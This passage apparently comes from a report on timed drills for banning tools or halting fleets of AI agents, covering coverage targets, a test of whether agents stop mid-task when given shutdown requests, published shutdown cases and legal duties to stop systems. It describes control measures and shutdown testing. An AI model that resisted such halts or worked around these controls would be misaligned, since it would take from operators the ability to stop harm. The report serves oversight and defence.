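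The organisers should include difficult cases, such as a sleeping laptop, an agent that cannot reach the policy server, a long export already in progress and ten unregistered agents. If staff find only seven of the ten, the operator's list is probably missing other agents too.

| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | First invented leak | A person receives the alert |
| Decision | A person receives the alert | Someone with authority orders a ban |
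| Preparation | The order | Publication of the ban |
| Coverage | Publication | 50%, 95% and 99% of agents refuse the test call |
| Work in progress | Publication | The last action under the old rule takes effect |
| Reversal | The order to lift the ban | 50%, 95% and 99% of agents can make the test call again |

Agents that the organisers know about only because they planted them still count in the total. If the operator has several kill switches, it should time each one, because staff can choose between them in an emergency only if they know how long each takes. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) recommends a fast switch that the software reads from local memory at every model call and that can act within seconds, in addition to the slower fleet-wide setting that most teams use.

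**Pass marks.** The right marks depend on how much harm the operator can tolerate. For the leaking lookup, the operator might require 50% coverage one minute after publication, 95% after 15 minutes and 99% after an hour. In the first hour, a fleet that only just met these marks would run for about 1,700 agent-hours under the old rule and make 17,000 forbidden lookups. More than two-thirds of those agent-hours would fall between the one-minute and 15-minute marks. The 95% mark is the one to tighten first, because moving it to five minutes would cut the total to about 960 agent-hours.

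The 10,000-agent fleet meets the first mark and fails the other two. With the gateway and the narrower password cancellation, it would meet all three, although it would reach 95% with no time to spare. A stricter example from arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, requires a new policy to reach every enforcement point within 15 minutes and at least 99.5% of requests to be checked against the active policy.

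At the 99% mark, 100 agents can still be without the ban. Staff should have to name each one, explain why it did not receive the ban, and say what will stop it.

Build jobs are also slow to drop a ban. If the nightly image at 02:00 includes the ban and the operator lifts it at 03:00, new build jobs will keep refusing the lookup for another 23 hours. Cancelling passwords is even harder to reverse, because the operator has to issue new ones and get them to the right agents. The drill should therefore end by reversing the change and confirming that agents can complete the test call.

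If the operator also relies on models to stop mid-task when told to, it needs to test this separately. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that uses recordings of earlier work. The tester cuts a recorded conversation at a chosen point, adds a shutdown request and observes how the agent responds. The cut point is a fraction of the way through the recording, so a tester could interrupt the same recording at 10%, 50% and 90%. The six kinds of request include an emergency halt from a human overseer and a scheduled shutdown. This method cannot replace the timed drill because it does not send a rule to running agents.

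### Published drills and shutdown times

No AI company appears to have published how long a restriction took to reach 50%, 95% or 99% of its agents. The published figures cover single components, whole models or the start of a response.

The fastest figures are for single agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the chipmaker NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved. Axios does not report how long any of these halts takes.

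The clearest case of a company cutting off all its customers at once came on Friday, June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled the models late that day, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and that Anthropic shut off every customer to be sure of complying. This was simpler than checking each user's nationality, but it also cut off customers whom the order did not cover. The government withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. Because a political decision set the ban's 18-day length, it is little evidence of how fast Anthropic could restore access.

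Agents that depended on those models would have lost access to them wherever they ran, so a vendor that controls access to a model can cut off even agents that never fetch a policy. However, the vendor cannot ban a single tool by withdrawing a model, and an operator may be able to switch its agents to another one.

Few AI companies say they have rehearsed emergency changes to their deployed models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies whether, in the past year, they had tested a global rollback to an earlier model within 12 hours, tested a rapid restriction of a model's capabilities, and held a full live emergency drill. Of the companies that responded, only the Chinese company Z.ai ticked all three. Anthropic referred to its published policies. OpenAI replied that it could do both the rollback and the restriction, citing its rollback of GPT-4o, but did not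 tick the drill. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours, twice the survey's limit, and happened more than a year before the institute finished collecting evidence.

OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the previous year's survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025). xAI and Zhipu ticked the two technical tests, and none of the three ticked the drill. Z.ai's 2026 answer therefore suggests some progress, but the survey did not ask for measured times. Cloudflare's April 2026 exercise tested emergency access to tools, not how fast a rule spreads.

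Since the break-in, OpenAI has been developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation. The tools would also end an evaluation automatically if staff do not answer an alert. Automatic stopping could remove most of the decision time, but it would also stop some harmless work.

### What law and company policies require

Most legal deadlines concern how soon a company must report an incident. A company could meet them while its agents continued to do harm.

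The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to stop quickly. Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical devices. According to the text published by the European Commission, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes. The article sets no deadline in hours, and these duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A customer-service agent that looks up travel bookings would probably not be high-risk.

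California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the most advanced models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Brookings says they must also publish safety frameworks that outline their incident response systems. AGORA's summary of the law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists no deadline for stopping a model.

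The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, would require large AI companies to maintain the means to halt a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the government could order a company to act. The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order, and officials would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Operators should likewise check an agent's confirmation. The bill sets no limit in hours, but ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

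| Rule | Time limit for reporting | Time limit for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | No number of hours | "Immediately", from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | 15 days | No number of hours |
| OpenAI's monitoring procedure | Alert to staff within 30 minutes (a target) | Pause after 30 more minutes unless staff can rule out a real problem |

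Companies' own safety policies are mostly as vague as the laws. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, Anthropic promised to "act promptly" if it could not immediately put required safeguards in place. OpenAI's half-hour limit is much more specific, but it governs the company's internal training and evaluations, so customers whose own agents are leaking data can't rely on it.

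An operator that needs a guaranteed time can ask for one in its contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that contracts include a "legal kill switch", which would revoke an agent's authority and every credential derived from it, including those of its subagents. The travel operator could add a deadline, such as requiring 95% of the agents a vendor runs for it to refuse a test call within 15 minutes of notice. It could also require the vendor to demonstrate this in an annual drill.
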